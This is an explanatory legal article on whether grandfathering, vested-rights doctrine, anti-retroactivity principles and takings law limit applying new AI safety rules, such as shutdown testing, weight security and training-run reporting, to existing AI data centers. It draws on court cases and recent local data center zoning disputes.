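# Grandfathering and Vested Rights as Limits on Applying New Safety Rules to Existing AI Computing Facilities

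## What does it mean to apply a new safety rule to a data center that already exists?

Grandfathering exempts what already exists from a new rule. The name comes from voting laws that Southern states passed around 1900, which excused men from literacy tests if their forefathers had been able to vote before Black Americans gained that right. A vested right is a related and usually stronger protection. It gives an owner the legal right to complete or continue a project under the rules in force when the government approved it or, in some states, when the owner applied. American courts and legislatures developed both ideas largely for ordinary property such as corner shops and coal plants. They now matter for artificial intelligence too, because companies train and run AI models in data centers, large buildings full of specialized chips, many of which opened before governments had settled on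 safety rules for the work inside them.

Suppose a city approved an AI computing facility in 2024, and its chips are now running. The state government wants to impose three requirements. The operator must have a system for shutting down the computation, and must test it. The operator must also better protect model weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them has the model. Someone must also report every large training run, the weeks or months of computation that produce a model. The first two requirements would take a retrofit, which is a change to an existing facility, its equipment or its operation to satisfy a rule that came after its approval. The owner objects that the facility already has its permits. The strength of that objection depends first on what the permits cover.

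### What the permits cover

Separate bodies each review and approve one aspect of a data center project, and no single agency approves the whole, according to the Utah Legislature's *Overview of state and local approvals in Utah* (2026).

| Approval | Who usually gives it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning and land use | City or county | Whether a data center may stand on the site, and the site's layout |
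| Building and fire | Local building and fire officials | Structure, wiring, batteries, fuel storage, emergency access |
| Air | State or local air agency | Emissions from backup engines and on-site turbines |
| Water | State water agencies, local utility | Water supply, stormwater, wastewater |
| Grid connection | Electric utility, sometimes with a state commission | Power supply, connection and its cost |

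A data center's air permit mostly covers its diesel generators, which supply power during outages. Utah requires an air approval order for any project whose equipment would emit at least five tons a year of a common pollutant. In areas that already fail air standards, a large company's generator fleet can need the stricter permit that the Clean Air Act requires of major polluters, according to Stanford Law School's *Getting to Yes* (2026). State and local agencies issue most of these permits under programs that meet federal minimums, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers*.

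These approvals also differ in how long they last. A certificate of occupancy is normally issued once. An air district's permit to operate in California typically comes up for renewal every year, according to Gravel2Gavel's *A Permitting Base Checklist for Data Centers and Power Plants*, a lawyers' list of the permits a private data center there might need. An operator who argues that it already has its permits can therefore have a strong claim for the building but a fairly weak one for the generators.

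None of the approvals on either list is a license to train AI. The closest items on the California checklist cover information-security standards and data transfers, and neither is permission to run a computation. The checklist also summarizes a July 2025 executive order that defines a large data center as one that needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI training and similar work. That definition identifies projects for faster federal permits and does not restrict training.

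This was still the position in early December 2026, though the evidence is indirect. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, reported on December 2 that the AI companies' September calls for oversight had produced no new laws and no real enforcement. They also reported that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was suggesting that Congress give the government authority to block training, which he would have little reason to do if a license were already required. A Senate draft would let Washington block unsafe models, but it was still under negotiation in September, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Amodei describes the AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as transparency legislation and argues that binding rules should come next.

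The city in the example probably attached no AI conditions either. AI Now Institute's *Establish Conditional Use Permits* explains that many places approve data centers "by right", meaning that a project that meets the zoning criteria is approved automatically and local officials cannot attach conditions. The city would then have no existing safety condition to tighten, and the owner would have no official act that approved the training.

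### The building, the chips and the work

A new safety rule can apply to a data center's building, the chips inside it, or the computing done on them. Owners have the most legal protection against rules on the building and the least against rules on the computing.

Zoning and building approvals attach to land and structures. The law of vested rights developed around these approvals because someone who pours a foundation in reliance on a permit cannot move it to a county with more favorable rules.

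Building and fire officials care about the heat and wiring of chips, but the standard approvals do not authorize particular chips, so the owner has no chip permit that could become a vested right. The owner still has ordinary property rights in the chips, and a government that seized them would have to pay for them. Short of seizure, American courts have long tolerated heavier regulation of movable goods, such as chips, than of land.

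A data center's computing work has the weakest claim to exemption from new rules because each job is new. A rule about next year's training runs governs future activity that no earlier approval covers. Governments already regulate the operation of existing data centers in this way. In spring and summer 2026, the Department of Energy issued emergency orders during extreme heat. Under some of them, grid operators and power companies had to make data centers run their backup generators as a last resort before the most serious grid emergency, as the EPA describes. The orders are a modest precedent because they were temporary and concerned electricity, but they did change how finished buildings operated without reopening their building permits.

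One company may own the building, another may own the chips, and a third may rent computing time to train its model. A vested right in the building belongs to the building's owner, and the company training the model cannot easily rely on it.

A regulator has some choice over whether a safety rule applies to the building, the chips, or the work done there. A shutdown requirement could cover the building's electrical switchgear, the chips' firmware, or the operator's ability to halt any training run within a set time and prove it twice a year. Rules to protect model weights could likewise require locked rooms, chips that encrypt their memory, or controls on who may copy files. Requirements to report training runs concern only the work. But if the only way to meet a rule about the work is to rebuild the data hall, a court is likely to consider the cost as well as the wording.

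### Five terms

The law has several names for the ways an existing thing can escape a new rule, or fail to.

- A *grandfather clause* is a provision in a new rule that exempts, wholly or for a time, what already exists. A shutdown law with a sentence excusing every data center that opened before 2027 would contain one.
- A *vested right* is a legal right to complete or continue a project under the earlier rules. In most states, a developer who has a valid building permit and has already built a good part of the data center can finish it even if the council then bans data centers from the district.
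- A *nonconforming use* is a lawful existing use of land that a later zoning rule would forbid but must tolerate, usually without expansion. A data center in an area that the city later reserves for housing may keep running but usually may not add a second hall.
- *Permit by rule* is permission that a general regulation gives in advance to anyone who meets its conditions, without individual review. Utah's general permit for construction stormwater comes close: a builder who disturbs an acre or more files a notice of intent instead of applying for an individual permit.
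- A *backfit* is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's term for a new or changed requirement that it imposes on an already approved nuclear facility. An order to add a second emergency water supply to a reactor from the 1970s would be one.

A rule can also spare existing facilities without an exemption clause if it applies only to new ones. Many local governments paused data center development in 2025 and 2026, some for as little as 45 days and others for a year, while facilities already running continued to operate. Perkins Coie's *The Rack Report* (2026) describes these measures as pauses on new data centers.

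### Where the protection comes from

How long an exemption lasts depends a good deal on who can repeal it. The Constitution is the hardest source to change, since an amendment needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. It also protects owners less than they tend to hope. In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court's leading case on retroactive civil laws, Justice John Paul Stevens reviewed the clauses that restrict retroactive laws, including the ban on punishing people under criminal laws passed after they acted, the bar on states impairing contracts, and the requirement that government pay when it takes private property. He wrote that these restrictions are "of limited scope". Where they don't apply, a court may not refuse to apply a civil statute as Congress intended merely because doing so would be unfair.

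Statutory exemptions come next. A legislature can remove one by passing another statute, but that can be hard. In 1990 both houses of Congress passed a civil rights bill that expressly reached earlier cases. The President vetoed it, complaining of "unfair retroactivity rules", and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding the veto, 66 to 34. Most zoning protections also belong at about this level, because they come from state statutes and state court decisions, which a state legislature can usually revise for future projects but a city council cannot.

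Agency rules are easier to change. An agency can amend its own regulation after public notice and comment if it stays within the powers Congress gave it and has good reasons. It can amend even rules that limit its own actions, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule on backfits.

A political bargain is the easiest to change because nobody has to repeal anything. The accord that the leading AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary. Six of them have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*), but a later administration could stop asking them to do so.

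This ranking reflects legal procedure, not political strength. A bargain with powerful supporters can outlast an unpopular regulation, and bargains can also be written into statutes. In its second attempt at civil rights legislation, in 1991, Congress left out the express retroactivity language, probably because the bill could not have passed with it, in Stevens's view. Congress also added a section exempting a single lawsuit against the Wards Cove Packing Company. Removing that exemption would then have required another act of Congress.

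### Two kinds of retroactivity

Most retrofit requirements are not retroactive under American law, which defines the word more narrowly than ordinary speech does. Owners who face a retrofit often call the new rule retroactive, and in the ordinary sense they have a point.

Barbara Landgraf ran a machine that made plastic bags at a plant in Tyler, Texas, where a coworker repeatedly harassed her. The trial judge found that the harassment was illegal but not severe enough to have forced her out of her job, so under the law at the time she could recover nothing. While her appeal was pending, Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which allowed damages in such cases, and she asked for them. The U.S. Supreme Court refused, with one justice dissenting.

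Under Stevens's test, a court first checks whether Congress expressly stated which cases the statute covers. If so, that settles the matter. If not, the court asks whether the statute "attaches new legal consequences to events completed before its enactment", for instance by increasing a person's liability for past conduct. Such a statute does not apply to the earlier events unless Congress clearly intended it to. The harassment ended before the 1991 act, and damages would have added liability for it, so the act did not apply.

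A law is not retroactive merely because it upsets someone's plans. In a footnote, Stevens gave the examples of a zoning change that disappoints people who bought land under the old rules and a gambling ban that harms someone halfway through building a casino. He treated both as plainly prospective. Quoting the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, he added that if everyone who relied on existing law were protected from changes to it, the law would be "ossified forever".

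Federal agencies face a tighter limit. In *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled against the government, holding that an agency generally cannot make retroactive rules unless Congress has expressly given it that power. The case concerned a 1981 formula for Medicare payments to hospitals, which a trial court struck down because the government had skipped public notice and comment. In 1984 the government reissued the formula, backdated it to 1981, and made seven hospitals return more than $2 million.

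Justice Antonin Scalia agreed and wrote separately to explain what agencies can still do. If the Treasury made income from a previously tax-free kind of trust taxable from next year, for example, existing trusts would become worse investments, but no one would owe tax on that income for earlier years. Scalia called this "secondary" retroactivity and thought it a normal effect of rulemaking. He wrote that the government could likewise have applied its new formula to the hospitals' future costs, even if they had signed long-term labor and supply contracts in reliance on the old one. An AI developer with a five-year lease on computing capacity would be in much the same position as those hospitals.

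Scalia thought, however, that a rule may be "arbitrary" or "capricious" if it makes a substantial past investment worthless after people relied on the earlier rule, and courts can strike it down on that ground. His opinion in *Bowen* was not binding because he wrote only for himself, but Stevens drew the same basic distinction six years later in a footnote to an opinion for the Court.

On this reasoning, all three demands in the example are ordinary forward-looking rules, so long as they start on a future date. The operator must have a tested shutdown system from that day on and is not penalized for the years without one. But a fine for having trained a model last year without the system would need, at the least, a clear instruction from the legislature. A duty to report new training runs is prospective, but it is arguable whether a duty to report a run that ended last spring is. In *Landgraf*,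 Scalia proposed identifying the activity the rule regulates and asking whether it happens after the rule takes effect. Under that test, the rule covers the old run if the regulated activity is filing reports, but not if it is training.

Stevens's casino example also shows how little this federal law has to do with zoning. A ban that applies to a half-built data center is prospective under *Landgraf*, yet the developer could often finish the building anyway, because state law may already have given it a vested right. The federal presumption concerns how courts read a statute when its timing is unclear, whereas a vested right binds the city council no matter how clearly it writes its ban.

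## When does a local building approval become a right that later rules cannot remove?

A developer usually gains a vested right by getting a valid building permit and then doing substantial work. A minority of states protect a project earlier, some from the day the developer files an application. In either case, the right lets the owner build a particular thing and use it for a particular purpose. It protects the owner much less against later rules on how to run the building, and most AI safety requirements would be rules of that kind.

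### The usual test: a permit and substantial work

The best-known version of the test comes from the California Supreme Court in *Avco Community Developers v. South Coast Regional Commission* (1976). Avco owned nearly 8,000 acres in Orange County, part of it on the coast. The county had zoned the land for a planned community, approved the map of a 74-acre tract and issued a grading permit. Avco had spent more than $2 million on storm drains, streets and other improvements by February 1973, when a voter initiative took effect that required anyone building near the shore to get a permit from a new coastal commission. Avco argued that its project was too far along to need one.

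The developer lost because it had no building permit. Under the court's test, a developer who has "performed substantial work and incurred substantial liabilities in good faith reliance" on a permit may finish what that permit describes. A grading permit does not describe any buildings, so it gives no right to construct them. The court feared that if early approvals were enough, landowners could freeze the zoning of large tracts for years before anyone had designed the buildings.

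A claim can fail on any part of the test. In most states, a permit that officials issued by mistake gives its holder no protection. Courts disagree about what counts as substantial spending. Some look at the sum spent, others at its share of the project's total cost, and many leave out the price of the land. A developer who hurries to pour concrete the week before a vote on new rules may have trouble showing good faith.

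California's legislature later gave developers ways to avoid the *Avco* rule. Since 1979, a city and a developer have been able to sign a development agreement that fixes the rules for a project in advance. A 1984 law also created a type of subdivision map that gives the developer vested rights once the map is approved.

### States that protect projects earlier

Washington State protects developers from later rule changes once they file a complete building permit application. In *Hull v. Hunt* (1958), its supreme court chose the application date largely so that judges would not have to examine each side's maneuvers to decide when spending became substantial. The legislature put the rule into statute in 1987. The drawback is that a developer can escape a new rule by filing just before it takes effect. But the court has kept the protection narrow. In *Abbey Road Group v. City of Bonney Lake*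 (2009), it refused to protect a developer who had applied for site plan approval but not for a building permit.

Chapter 245 of the Texas Local Government Code requires a city or county to judge a project by the rules in force when the developer filed the first application in the series of permits the project needs. That application can be a development plan or a plat, the map that divides land into lots. A data center whose developer filed a plat in 2024 can therefore get its building permit in 2027 under the 2024 rules. Cities may let a project lapse after five years without progress.

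Northern Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centers. Section 15.2-2307 of the Virginia Code keeps the spending requirement but does not require a building permit. The developer must obtain a "significant affirmative governmental act" that allows a specific project, rely on it in good faith, and take on extensive obligations or substantial expenses in pursuing the project. A rezoning for a specific use or an approved site plan can qualify as such an act.

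### How the data center disputes turned out

Local rules on data centers changed quickly in 2025 and 2026, often while projects were partway through approval. On November 3, 2026, voters sided with limiting data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to a Ballotpedia count reported in *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* (Giella, 2026). The table orders the main disputes by how far each project had progressed.

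| Project | Stage when the rule changed | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hill County, Texas | Contracts to buy land | County dropped its pause |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Draft site plan filed | Ohio Supreme Court ruled for the village |
| Bethlehem, Pennsylvania | Plans filed | City approved them under the old rules |
| Inver Grove Heights, Minnesota | Proposal under way, site plan not yet approved | City exempted the project |
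| Nashville, Tennessee | Applications filed, site plan rejected | Zoning board found no vested right |
| Chatham County, North Carolina | Written zoning confirmation, over $11 million spent | State judge exempted the project |
| Trenton, Ohio | Permits in hand, construction begun, over $42 million spent | Federal suit pending |

Projects further along have mostly done better. The exceptions arose because state laws differ, or because the local government lacked the power to act or the money to keep fighting.

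RCM Hill, the Texas developer, stated in its complaint that it had contracts to buy more than 800 acres for over $80 million. Land contracts alone would not create a vested right under the usual test, but the company argued that Texas counties, unlike cities, generally have no zoning authority, and it sued for $100 million. Two weeks after adopting the moratorium, a pause of up to a year, the county commissioners voted unanimously to end it (The Texas Tribune, 2026). *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*, a review of such cases by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the developer then dropped its suit in return for $100,000 in legal fees.

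A project's progress matters little when a developer challenges the moratorium itself. In Imperial County, California, a developer argues that an emergency ordinance requires a "current and immediate threat" to public health, safety or welfare, and that local opposition isn't one. WilmerHale notes that at a July 2026 hearing, the court pressed the county to identify the harm that justified its moratorium. In Forsyth County, North Carolina, commissioners rejected a moratorium after their attorney warned of legal challenges (Laissle, 2026, *Forsyth rejects data center moratorium proposal over legal concerns*).

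Moratoriums typically hold up in court, a legal expert told Allnutt (2026) in *Gibraltar faces data center developer lawsuit after city passes moratorium*. The expert thought the federal suit over a proposed 100-megawatt data center in Gibraltar, Michigan, might be a way to bring the city to the negotiating table.

The clearest ruling so far on filed plans comes from a dispute in Lordstown. Bristolville 25 Developer bought land in the village in February 2025 and submitted a draft site plan for four three-story data centers in October 2025. The next day, the village told the company that a ban was pending. The council passed the ban two weeks later and replaced it in January 2026 with a moratorium, which it has extended through the end of the year.

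Bristolville asked the Ohio Supreme Court to make the village process the plan under the old rules. It had a respectable argument, because Ohio is not a pure permit-and-spending state. In *Gibson v. Oberlin* (1960), the same court had held that an owner secures the right to a permit "upon the filing of the application for the permit". On October 20, 2026, the court ruled unanimously for Lordstown. According to Court News Ohio's *Village Can Reject Data Center Construction Application After Moratorium Imposed* (2026), Bristolville had no application to protect because it had not finished the preliminary steps that the village requires before anyone can apply for a zoning permit. The ruling gives Ohio towns a reason to place the permit application at the end of a long review, since a developer stays exposed to rule changes until it applies.

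Bethlehem's developers had also filed plans but received no approval when the city adopted new data center zoning in October 2026, yet they got the opposite result. On November 12 the planning commission approved the project 5–0. Its chairman explained that the commission had to apply the old ordinance because the developers had submitted the plans before the change. Under Pennsylvania's planning code, a later zoning change cannot count against a developer who has properly filed a land development plan. The developers still need state approvals for sewer and stormwater plans before they can get building permits. Giella reported that they have also said they will try to meet as many of the new requirements as possible.

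Inver Grove Heights exempted a proposed data center from its moratorium because of the financial risk of a lawsuit. The council adopted the one-year moratorium in June 2026 by 3 votes to 2, and QLevr, the developer of the 55,000-square-foot data center, sued in July. City officials said that losing could cost at least $20 million. QLevr offered to drop the suit without damages if the city let the project continue, and the council agreed on September 14. Tony Scales, who had voted for the moratorium, said that if the city kept fighting, residents would pay a lot and the project would still go ahead, according to MPR News' *Inver Grove Heights data center project exempted from city moratorium* (2026). No court decided whether QLevr had a vested right, so the exemption shows how a threat of damages can protect a project whose legal claim remains uncertain.

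**Applications filed, then rejected.** DC BLOX, an Atlanta company, wants to build a data center next to the Nashville Zoo. Nashville adopted a six-month moratorium on data center permits and, in late July 2026, stricter permanent rules. DC BLOX sued the city in federal court over the moratorium. In October the judge largely dismissed the suit (Akers, *Federal Judge Dismisses DC BLOX Lawsuit Against Metro*). The company had been inconsistent about what kind of property interest it was claiming, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*. The dismissal was without prejudice, and the judge gave the company 21 days to refile (Byrom 2026, *DC Blox Lawsuit Thrown Out By Judge, Preliminary Injunction Denied*).

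Nashville's zoning administrator, Joey Hargis, decided that DC BLOX could proceed under the old rules because it applied before the new ones passed. The zoo and a council member appealed to the city's Board of Zoning Appeals. The zoo's representative argued that the city had rejected the company's site plan in June and that vesting under state law required an issued building permit, which DC BLOX did not have. The company's lawyer replied that DC BLOX was "vested in a use" rather than in a permit. On December 3 the board sided with the zoo, though its chairman called the state law "weirdly written". DC BLOX can appeal to a state court, according to The Nashville Focal's *Nashville Zoning Board Deals Setback to DC BLOX Data Center Near Zoo* (2026).

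**Written confirmation and money spent**
Eco TIP West planned a 750-megawatt data center in Chatham County, North Carolina, on land the county had rezoned for heavy industry in 2018. In October 2025 the company was about to lose its place in the queue for power, and the electric utility, Duke Energy, wanted proof that the zoning allowed a data center. On October 29 the county issued a zoning interpretation with a permit number, and the next day the planning director confirmed that the use was allowed by right. On February 11, 2026, the county adopted a twelve-month moratorium.

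The developer sued in April. According to Eco TIP West's *Complaint* (2026), the company had spent more than $11 million in reliance on its approvals, and the zoning document was a development permit that nobody had appealed within the 30-day limit. The company also cited North Carolina's moratorium statute, which, unless there is an imminent threat to public health or safety, exempts projects on which a developer has spent substantial sums in good-faith reliance on an earlier valid approval. By September a state judge had exempted the developer from the ban, according to Law360's *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban*.

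Eco TIP would probably have lost in California under *Avco* because the county had confirmed what the land could be used for but had not approved a building. The $11 million spent also looks small, at well under one percent of the billions of dollars it costs to build a 750-megawatt data center.

**Under construction.** Prologis, a real estate company, has the strongest factual case of any developer in the table. In 2025 Trenton, Ohio, amended its zoning to allow data centers in an industrial district. The city began approving plans for the company's nearly one-million-square-foot project that September and issued a zoning certificate on December 16. A neighbor appealed the site plan approval in April 2026 and lost in June. In November about 80 percent of voters approved a charter amendment that bans construction of data centers drawing more than 25 megawatts, and Prologis plans 250 megawatts.

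Lawyers for residents wrote to the city on November 9 demanding that it revoke the zoning certificate. Prologis sued three days later, citing more than $42 million in construction and other development costs. The company argues that the ban is unconstitutional and cannot apply to a "vested, permitted and substantially constructed project". Construction was continuing when Knobel (2026) reported on the suit in *Prologis sues Trenton over voter-approved data center restrictions*.

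If the facts are as Prologis describes them, it should win on vesting under both the usual test and *Gibson*. The residents' best argument may concern the spring of 2026, when the city kept issuing permits while the neighbor's appeal was pending. A court could decide that Prologis spent money in those months at its own risk. The residents asked to join the case on November 19, and their lawyers argued that the city and the developer, though formally opponents, "actually share a common goal", according to *Trenton residents intervene to protect voter-approved data center ban after developer's challenge* (Nissley, 2026).

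### Attacking the approval itself

Because only a valid approval can vest, opponents often try to overturn the approval instead of changing the rules. In May 2026, a Minnesota judge ordered Ryan Companies to halt construction of a large data center in Pine Island until the court could hear a claim that the city's environmental review was inadequate, according to MPR News (2026). In August, a Massachusetts judge temporarily blocked the expansion of a data center in Lowell after finding that opponents might well prove they had not had a full opportunity to be heard, according to Law360's *Mass. Data Center's Expansion Paused For Now*. Property owners and environmental groups in Stokes County, North Carolina, have asked a court to undo the rezoning of 1,844 acres, alleging procedural, factual and legal errors, according to Inside Climate News' *In N.C., Stokes County Approves a Data Center Rezoning*.

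Deadlines limit appeals against local approvals. In East Whiteland, Pennsylvania, residents appealed a 2018 zoning decision and a 2024 plan approval for one data center. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a judge dismissed both appeals in 2026, after opponents had argued that they came far too late. By then the developers were preparing the site.

Pennsylvania also treats a plan as approved if the local government misses its deadline to decide. A Lycoming County judge has allowed a challenge to the "deemed approval" of a proposed 100-acre data center project in Muncy Township to go forward, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *Judge says appeal of Muncy Township data center's 'deemed approval' can move* (2026).

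### Is it fair to change the rules?

Developers say that they did what the government asked. According to Eco TIP's complaint, the county rezoned the land to attract industry and promoted it as ready to build on. County officials then confirmed the use in writing. The company alleges that they later planned the moratorium in closed meetings that excluded the company. QLevr complained that Inver Grove Heights had chosen to "change course at the eleventh hour". Hargis, Nashville's zoning administrator, said that he liked the new ordinance and disliked the outcome, but "you can't change the rules midstream".

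Residents reply that they never gave these approvals. In Trenton, officials changed the zoning and issued the certificate, and voters rejected the result the first time they had a direct say. Local activist Lorie Blankenship argues that residents should have vetted the project before anyone cleared the land. In Nashville, the zoo made the more technical argument that DC BLOX lacked the permit that protects a builder and had first applied before it owned the site, without the then-owner's permission. Lordstown's officials could argue that Bristolville knew about the ban a day after filing.

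The developers' argument is strongest when officials approved a specific project and the developer then spent money because of that approval. It is weak when the developer only hoped the zoning would stay the same, since any landowner could say that. The usual test separates these cases fairly well. Its main drawback is that a developer may not know whether it has spent enough until a judge decides.

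### After the building opens

Zoning rules let a data center that has become a nonconforming use continue operating, but on terms meant to end that use eventually. In Virginia, a local government may require the owner to follow current zoning if the owner enlarges the building or stops the use for more than two years. Ohio's statute also normally allows two years of disuse, though a city may shorten that to as little as six months.

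Some local governments already apply the limit on growth to data centers. Durham County, North Carolina, adopted a nine-month moratorium in August 2026 that bars existing data centers from expanding beyond 100,000 square feet in total, according to *Durham Board of County Commissioners Approve Data Center Moratorium* (Jones, 2026).

Square footage is a poor measure of a computing facility's growth, because an operator can install more powerful chips that draw twice the electricity without enlarging the building. Courts generally let a nonconforming business grow naturally, for example by serving more customers, but not change into something substantially different. Whether a chip upgrade counts as natural growth is unsettled. A new substation or cooling plant would more easily count as an expansion, and would usually need a new permit anyway.

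Some cities also force nonconforming uses to end after a grace period meant to let the owner recover the investment, a practice known as amortization. In *City of Los Angeles v. Gage* (1954), a California appeals court upheld a rule that gave a plumbing supply business in a residential area five years to leave. Other states do not allow this. The Ohio Supreme Court struck down a forced phase-out of a junkyard in *City of Akron v. Chapman* (1953), and Pennsylvania's highest court rejected amortization altogether in *PA Northwestern Distributors v. Zoning Hearing Board* (1991), where a bookstore had been given 90 days to comply. Since 2023, Texas has required cities to compensate owners or let them keep operating until they recover their losses.

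A town in Ohio can block a data center at the site plan stage, as Lordstown did, but would have great difficulty closing one that is already running. Where amortization is lawful, a court would have to decide which investment to count, because a data center's shell can last for decades while its chips may pay for themselves within a few years.

### Does a right to build cover how the facility is run?

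A local building approval usually does not become a right that later rules cannot remove. In *Rhod-A-Zalea & 35th v. Snohomish County* (1998), a company had been digging peat since before the county's zoning forbade it, and the county told it to get a grading permit under a later code. The company argued that its old right excused it. Washington's supreme court held that a nonconforming use must obey reasonable later safety and welfare regulations unless they would immediately end the use. The company could therefore keep its peat mine, but it was not exempt from such regulations.

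Fire safety law can also impose new requirements on existing buildings. Model fire codes have a chapter for these buildings and require sprinklers in some of them. After a fire at the Station nightclub in Rhode Island killed 100 people in 2003, the state ended exemptions that had let older nightclubs go without sprinklers.

Vesting statutes usually leave room for such rules, either because they protect only against zoning changes or because they contain safety exceptions.

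| State | Later requirements that can still reach an approved project |
|---|---|
| California | For vesting subdivision maps, conditions needed to prevent danger to health or safety, or to comply with state or federal law |
| Washington | For approved subdivisions, rules that answer a serious threat to public health or safety |
| Texas | Rules on utility connections, and rules to prevent imminent injury or destruction of property, within limits |
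| Virginia | For approved site plans, changes that state law requires, or that respond to new circumstances substantially affecting health or safety |
| North Carolina | For site-specific plans, building, fire, electrical and similar codes that apply to everyone, and measures against serious hazards at or near the site |
| Tennessee | Building safety codes, and standards that state or federal law requires |

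A county that discovers a fire danger in a type of backup battery could probably use any of the safety exceptions. It would struggle to use them against the risk that someone steals a model's weights, or that a model trained at the site helps a criminal in another country. North Carolina's hazard exception, for instance, concerns dangers on the property or in its immediate vicinity, and Texas requires the threat to be imminent.

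However, an AI safety rule rarely needs these exceptions. None of the state's three requirements for the facility approved in 2024 changes what may stand on the land or how big it may be. These requirements resemble the grading permit in *Rhod-A-Zalea* more than the ban in Trenton.

A state rule also faces fewer vested-rights limits than a local one. Chapter 245 in Texas binds cities, counties and other local bodies, but not the state legislature. California's development agreements give way when a later state or federal law conflicts with them. Washington's supreme court similarly held in *Snohomish County v. Pollution Control Hearings Board* (2016) that the state's vesting statutes did not shield developers from stormwater rules that the state had required counties to adopt. A developer who passes the *Avco* test can still hold off a state agency as well as a city. But that test protects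 the right to complete a building "in accordance with the terms of the permit", and a building permit has no terms about training runs.

Operating rules are harder to classify when they have the same effect as a land-use ban. If Trenton's 25-megawatt limit applied to the operation of data centers as well as their construction, a finished 250-megawatt facility would have to shut down nine-tenths of its capacity, and a court would likely see that as taking away the use itself. A shutdown requirement that forced the owner to rebuild the electrical system would fall between that and an ordinary operating rule. Judges would probably consider the cost, how long the owner had to comply, and whether the facility could keep running in the meantime.

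No court answered that question in the 2025 and 2026 disputes described here, because each concerned whether a company could build or enlarge a data center, rather than an AI safety rule for one already running.

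## How far does the US Constitution protect owners of existing facilities?

The Constitution rarely stops a government from applying a new safety rule to an existing facility. More often it determines whether the government must pay the owner, and usually the government owes nothing. Most claims rest on the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, which requires "just compensation" when a federal, state or local government takes private property for public use. Seizing a building is a taking. Since *Pennsylvania Coal v. Mahon* (1922), a rule that leaves the owner in possession can also be a taking, known as a regulatory taking, if it "goes too far".

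### Shutting down a lawful business

In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a Los Angeles ban on brickmaking in one district, even though it applied to an existing brickyard and the owner received no compensation. J. C. Hadacheck had bought the land when it was outside the city. The city later annexed it, houses went up nearby, and the council imposed the ban. Hadacheck said that the land was worth $800,000 as a brickyard and at most $60,000 for anything else. The Court reasoned that protecting a business because it was there first would "fix a city forever in its primitive conditions". In 1962, the Court also upheld a town safety ordinance that ended digging at a gravel mine that had operated since 1927.

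Courts now decide most regulatory takings claims under *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). The owner of Grand Central Terminal wanted to build an office tower of more than 50 stories on top of it, and the city's landmarks commission refused. The Court found no taking, partly because the owner could still earn money from the building as a terminal. It told judges to weigh three factors: the rule's economic impact on the owner, how far it interferes with "distinct investment-backed expectations", and the character of the government's action.

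Takings claims against regulation almost always fail, although outcomes should be hard to predict because the Court never said how much each factor counts. *An Empirical Study of Implicit Takings* (James Krier and Stewart Sterk, 2016) found this high failure rate in more than 2,000 reported decisions from 1979 to 2012. Reported decisions leave out settlements, though, so owners probably get more from these claims than the failure rate suggests.

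The Supreme Court of Ohio's *State ex rel. AWMS Water Solutions, L.L.C. v. Mertz* (2026) is the closest recent parallel to a safety shutdown of an AI facility. AWMS, a wastewater company, got state permits in 2013 for two disposal wells near Niles and spent about $5.6 million on them. Soon after the wells opened in 2014, two small earthquakes struck nearby. Regulators blamed the wells and ordered both to stop operating. One reopened within weeks, but the well that had taken 95 percent of the waste stayed shut until May 2021.

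The justices ruled 7–0 in April 2026 that Ohio owed AWMS nothing, and they later refused to reconsider, according to Business Journal Daily's *Ohio Supreme Court declines to reconsider injection well ruling*. To judge the company's expectations, they looked at whether it had entered a heavily regulated industry, knew about the problem behind the order, and could have foreseen such an order. AWMS had warned its own investors that an earthquake could lead the state to suspend the wells. The justices also thought the state could act before a larger earthquake came. The company claimed losses of more than $13.2 million, but the lower court put the loss between $201,150 and $359,573.

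An AI company whose investor documents warn of coming AI regulation would face the same argument. Courts look mainly at what the owner knew when it acquired the property. Someone who bought a data center site in 2024 bought it after President Biden's October 2023 order calling for reports on the largest training runs. Someone who bought chips after President Trump revoked that order in January 2025 could argue that they expected less regulation, though the revocation did not guarantee that no rule would follow.

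An AI regulator would probably have a harder case than Ohio did. The earthquakes in Ohio had already happened, and nobody disputed that the wells caused them, whereas a rule on training runs may have to be based on a forecast of harm.

### Total loss and temporary bans

David Lucas paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots in South Carolina in 1986, and two years later the state barred him from building houses on them. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a rule that "deprives land of all economically beneficial use" is a taking, and the government must pay for it however good its reasons. The government owes nothing, though, if the use was already prohibited by the state's property law or by its nuisance law, which forbids using land in ways that harm others. Justice Scalia gave the example of a nuclear plant found to sit on an earthquake fault.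 The government could order its removal without compensation, even if the land had no other productive use.

A regulator could use this exception against an AI facility only if a court accepted that training a dangerous model had always been a nuisance. Nuisance law developed around smoke, noise and floods, and a judge would have to extend it a long way to cover harm that someone causes in another country with a copied model.

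Few owners can show a total loss. In *On the Twenty-Fifth Anniversary of Lucas*, Carol Brown and Dwight Merriam (2017) found 27 successful claims among about 1,700 cases, a success rate of 1.6 percent. The total-loss rule also concerns land. Justice Scalia wrote that owners of movable property should expect that new regulation might make it worthless, at least if its only productive use is sale or manufacture for sale. That remark may not cover chips, because data center operators use them rather than sell them.

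Temporary bans fall outside the *Lucas* rule. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Court considered a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe and told judges to weigh such bans under the *Penn Central* factors. It added that a ban of more than a year may deserve "special skepticism". Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction* therefore warns cities that courts will judge their temporary bans case by case.

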